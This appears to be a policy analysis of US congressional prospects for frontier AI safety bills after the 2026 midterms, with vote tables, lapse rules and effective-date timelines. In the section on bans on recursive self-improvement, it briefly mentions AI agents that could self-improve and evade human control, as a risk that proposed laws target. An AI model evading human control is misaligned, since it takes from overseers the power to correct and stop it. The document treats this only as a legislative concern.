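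On 19 December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to keep frontier models from helping anyone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out major cyberattacks. Romney and three of the others had published a framework for such a law in April, but the bill they introduced eight months later had only 15 days to pass before that Congress ended.

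Romney and his cosponsors can't have expected the bill to pass. He was retiring, and introducing it put a finished text on the public record before he left. Several 2026 bills share its basic design, an office in the Commerce Department that examines frontier models for catastrophic risks.

### What happened after the 2026 election

Ted Cruz told Everett and Gold in September that any markup of his AI safety bill would have to take place in the lame-duck session. There was no public sign of a markup by 8 December. Cruz would chair the Commerce Committee only until early January, so he had about three weeks left to hold one, and he still needed an agreed text. The Senate's leaders were spending those weeks on the defense bill and government funding. Apart from the chip controls in the defense bill, the earlier 2026 measures on catastrophic AI risk had made no visible progress since the election.

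However, the terms on offer had changed, as none of the newest texts would override stronger state laws. Democrats had less reason to offer preemption once they knew they would control the agenda. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said in an interview on 6 December that "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing" (Popli 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Members who share her view have little reason to accept a Republican draft in the last month of a Republican Congress.

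SAFE and MONITOR, the two new texts on testing and licensing, came out about a month before this Congress was due to end. SAFE was a discussion draft with no bill number or committee votes to lose, so its sponsors could collect objections in December and introduce a corrected version in January. Adam Schiff would have to reintroduce MONITOR under a new number, but he would lose almost no other progress because the bill had barely advanced. Publishing early also helps sponsors compete for attention while incoming chairs are choosing what to take up first. John Hickenlooper's letter of 19 November had asked the next majority leader for a "day-one plan", and a member with a complete text is better placed to get it into such a plan.

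### What starts over and what carries over

On 3 January the bills lose their numbers, cosponsors, committee referrals and votes. The House Science Committee's 29–0 vote for H.R. 9363, the bill on CAISI, will have no formal effect in the new Congress. Signatures on discharge petitions lapse too. Each sponsor has to reintroduce the text and ask colleagues to sign on again, and earlier supporters can decline. Jay Obernolte, for example, could decline to support a new FRONTIER Act without having to remove his name from a bill.

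The parliamentarians then refer each bill as if it were new, so a bill whose text has changed may go to a different committee. Some committee chairs will also change. Maria Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of Senate Commerce, and her October framework calls for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Rand Paul will lose the chair of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, where a kill switch bill would probably go, but he will still be able to object to unanimous consent, which is how he stopped John Kennedy's bill.

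The House adopts new rules at the start of each Congress by a simple majority, and usually reserves its first ten bill numbers for the Speaker's priorities. The Senate's rules stay in force from one Congress to the next, so the 60-vote threshold for ending debate remains unless senators change it. The Senate also has to agree on how many seats each party gets on each committee. In 2021, when control of the chamber changed in January, senators didn't agree on this until 3 February.

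Much of the work carries over informally. Sponsors can reuse the wording of a bill, and committees can draw on earlier hearing transcripts, reports and cost estimates. Staff remember which clauses caused trouble, though some staff will lose their jobs. The majority gets most of the money for committee staff, so Republicans will have fewer staff to work on their version of an AI bill in 2027, and Democrats will have more.

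In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, educated senators about AI partly through off-the-record sessions with outside experts. Hickok and Rotenberg objected at the time, and *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) argues that Schumer should not repeat them. The sessions did lead to a published list of priorities in 2024, but a public hearing would also have given later committees a record of what companies had promised and what critics had said in reply.

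When leaders want a bill, starting over takes little time. The House passed the Laken Riley Act, on detaining immigrants accused of theft, in March 2024, but it died in the Senate when that Congress ended. Republican leaders listed it in the House's opening-day rules in January 2025, and Trump signed it on 29 January, 26 days into the new Congress. The CREATE AI Act, which expired at the same time, did not get back through committee in the House until June 2026.

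### The new majorities and the veto

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), Democrats had won 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 by 1 December 2026, with three undecided. In the Senate, Democrats and the independents who side with them would hold 56 seats to the Republicans' 44. Hakeem Jeffries of New York was due to become Speaker, and Democratic senators had just chosen Schumer over Chris Van Hollen as their leader.

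Those numbers make it much easier to pass a bill and somewhat easier to override a veto. The table shows how many Republicans would have to join a united Democratic side if every member voted. The first column uses the House membership of early January 2026, when four seats were vacant.

| Step | Republicans needed in early 2026 | Republicans needed from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 3 | 0 |
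| End a filibuster in the Senate | 13 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 75 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 20 | 11 |

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. With 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. If Democrats also won all three undecided House races, they would need 28 House Republicans. Absences lower the number of votes required. If 15 House Republicans were absent, 280 votes would be enough, and Democrats would need 21 Republicans instead of 31.

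It is realistic to expect four Republicans to vote to end a filibuster. Josh Hawley, Kennedy, Cruz and Thune all supported some federal duty on AI developers in September 2026, and their terms all run past 2027. But they didn't support the same duty, and a bill that all four would vote for might be too weak for some Democrats. Each Democrat who opposed it would have to be replaced by another Republican.

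An override is much harder. It would need the votes of 11 Republican senators, a quarter of those in the new Senate, and 31 Republican representatives, more than a sixth of those in the new House. At most six House Republicans helped launch any of the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, the Stop Rogue AI Act and SAFE. Others might vote for such a bill when it first passed, but to override a veto they would have to defy their own president in a recorded vote. Democrats are therefore more likely to get a law by finding terms that Trump will accept, or by attaching the measure to a bill that he needs.

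### What Democrats plan for 2027

Within days of the election, lawmakers and aides described plans for many bills on AI systems and data centers, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. The plans include a bill on AI companies' liability for their products and measures to protect households from higher energy prices (Wilkins, 2026, *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*). A spokesperson for Schumer told Giella that Schumer had been working with incoming chairs for months and wanted to "hit the ground running" with comprehensive legislation.

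Democrats can claim some public backing for this. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice for Congress. But the question combined the two, so the result includes people who were angry about electricity bills and had no view on superintelligence. Investors expected new rules of some kind. Technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026).

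#### Bans on recursive self-improvement

Greg Casar wants the new Congress to pass a short ban on recursive self-improvement, and several other Democrats, including Hickenlooper, have moved toward a similar position. Van Hollen's plan would prohibit self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a conditional ban. His Human Control Over AI Act would outlaw self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until the federal government has put safeguards in place (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*). The condition could be useful against an administration that dislikes regulation. Under most of the testing bills, companies can carry on if officials do nothing, but Khanna's ban would stay in force if officials refused to write safeguards, so companies that wanted to resume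 the work would have a reason to lobby for rules.

Either kind of ban could be much shorter than a licensing bill, but its drafters would still have to specify how much of the research a person must do.

#### Pauses, testing and investigations

Slotkin wants an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, on building data centers and on selling powerful chips to China. She also proposes a joint committee modeled on the 1946 Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which, unlike most joint committees, could approve bills. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a separate AI panel. Schumer had not taken a position on a joint committee.

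Other Democrats would prefer to regulate AI without stopping its development. Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, spoke of "responsible regulations" that also foster innovation. The party was already divided before the election. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* described some Democrats as seeking compromise with Republicans and others as seeking sweeping rules. Ted Lieu was then on a House Democratic panel choosing AI policies for a future majority. With 259 Democrats in the House, Jeffries can lose 41 and still pass a bill, but Schumer can lose only a few of his 56 in the Senate.

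George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, are launching the bipartisan House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Whitesides rejects the idea that the only options are doing nothing and banning AI. A caucus is a voluntary group and can't mark up a bill, but it could help members agree on one text before taking it to the committees.

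Van Hollen also wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, a group of experts that advised Congress on science until members defunded it in 1995. The office could help members judge testing standards without relying on AI companies or the White House. Hiring staff would take time, so the office would be more useful in the second year of the new Congress than in the first.

The new chairs can investigate without Republican votes or Trump's signature. A committee can call executives to testify, subpoena documents and ask the administration how it tests models. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked on election night about planting "new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". Investigations could reveal facts that are still secret, such as the terms of the White House's testing framework, but they don't place duties on developers, and they would take up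 committee time that members could otherwise spend on a markup.

State governments may act sooner than Congress. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. If those states pass their own AI laws in 2027, companies will want preemption more than they did in 2026 and may accept stricter federal rules to get it. But Democrats in Congress from those states will have more state laws to protect, which could make them less willing to accept such a trade.

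### When a law from 2027 would take effect

The dates below assume that a member introduces a bill like SAFE on 5 January 2027, with the same 18-month delay before most duties take effect. They also assume that Trump signs the bill, that the delay runs from his signature, and that the Commerce Department meets its deadlines. The first two rows use the pace of the TikTok law, which took 50 days from introduction to signature, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which took 123.

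| How the bill passes | Signed | Most duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| At the pace of the TikTok law | 24 February 2027 | 24 August 2028 |
| At the pace of the TAKE IT DOWN Act | 8 May 2027 | 8 November 2028 |
| In a defense bill signed on 18 December 2027 | 18 December 2027 | 18 June 2029 |
| In a year-end package signed on 23 December 2028 | 23 December 2028 | 23 June 2030 |

The first row is very optimistic for a bill that would regulate a whole industry. Both precedents had the support of the president and House leaders, and the second had almost no opponents. Committees may not be ready to mark up bills until February. A contested bill would then need hearings, a House vote, a week or more on the Senate floor, and another round of votes if the chambers disagreed. The defense bill is a more plausible route for text that the committees have agreed on by the autumn.

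Even in the second row, the delay written into the bill accounts for 18 of the 22 months between introduction and the start of most duties. Sponsors could save more time by cutting that delay to nine months than by passing the bill in a single day. They could also set separate start dates for different duties, so that companies reported incidents within weeks while the government hired evaluators for testing.

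SAFE's emergency orders would be available almost at once, but Trump's Commerce Secretary would decide whether to use them. His administration would also write most of the standards and do most of the hiring during the 18 months, except in the case shown in the table's last row. On the defense bill's schedule, most duties would begin five months after the next president took office on 20 January 2029. A new secretary could then enforce the standards, but might first have to rewrite them.
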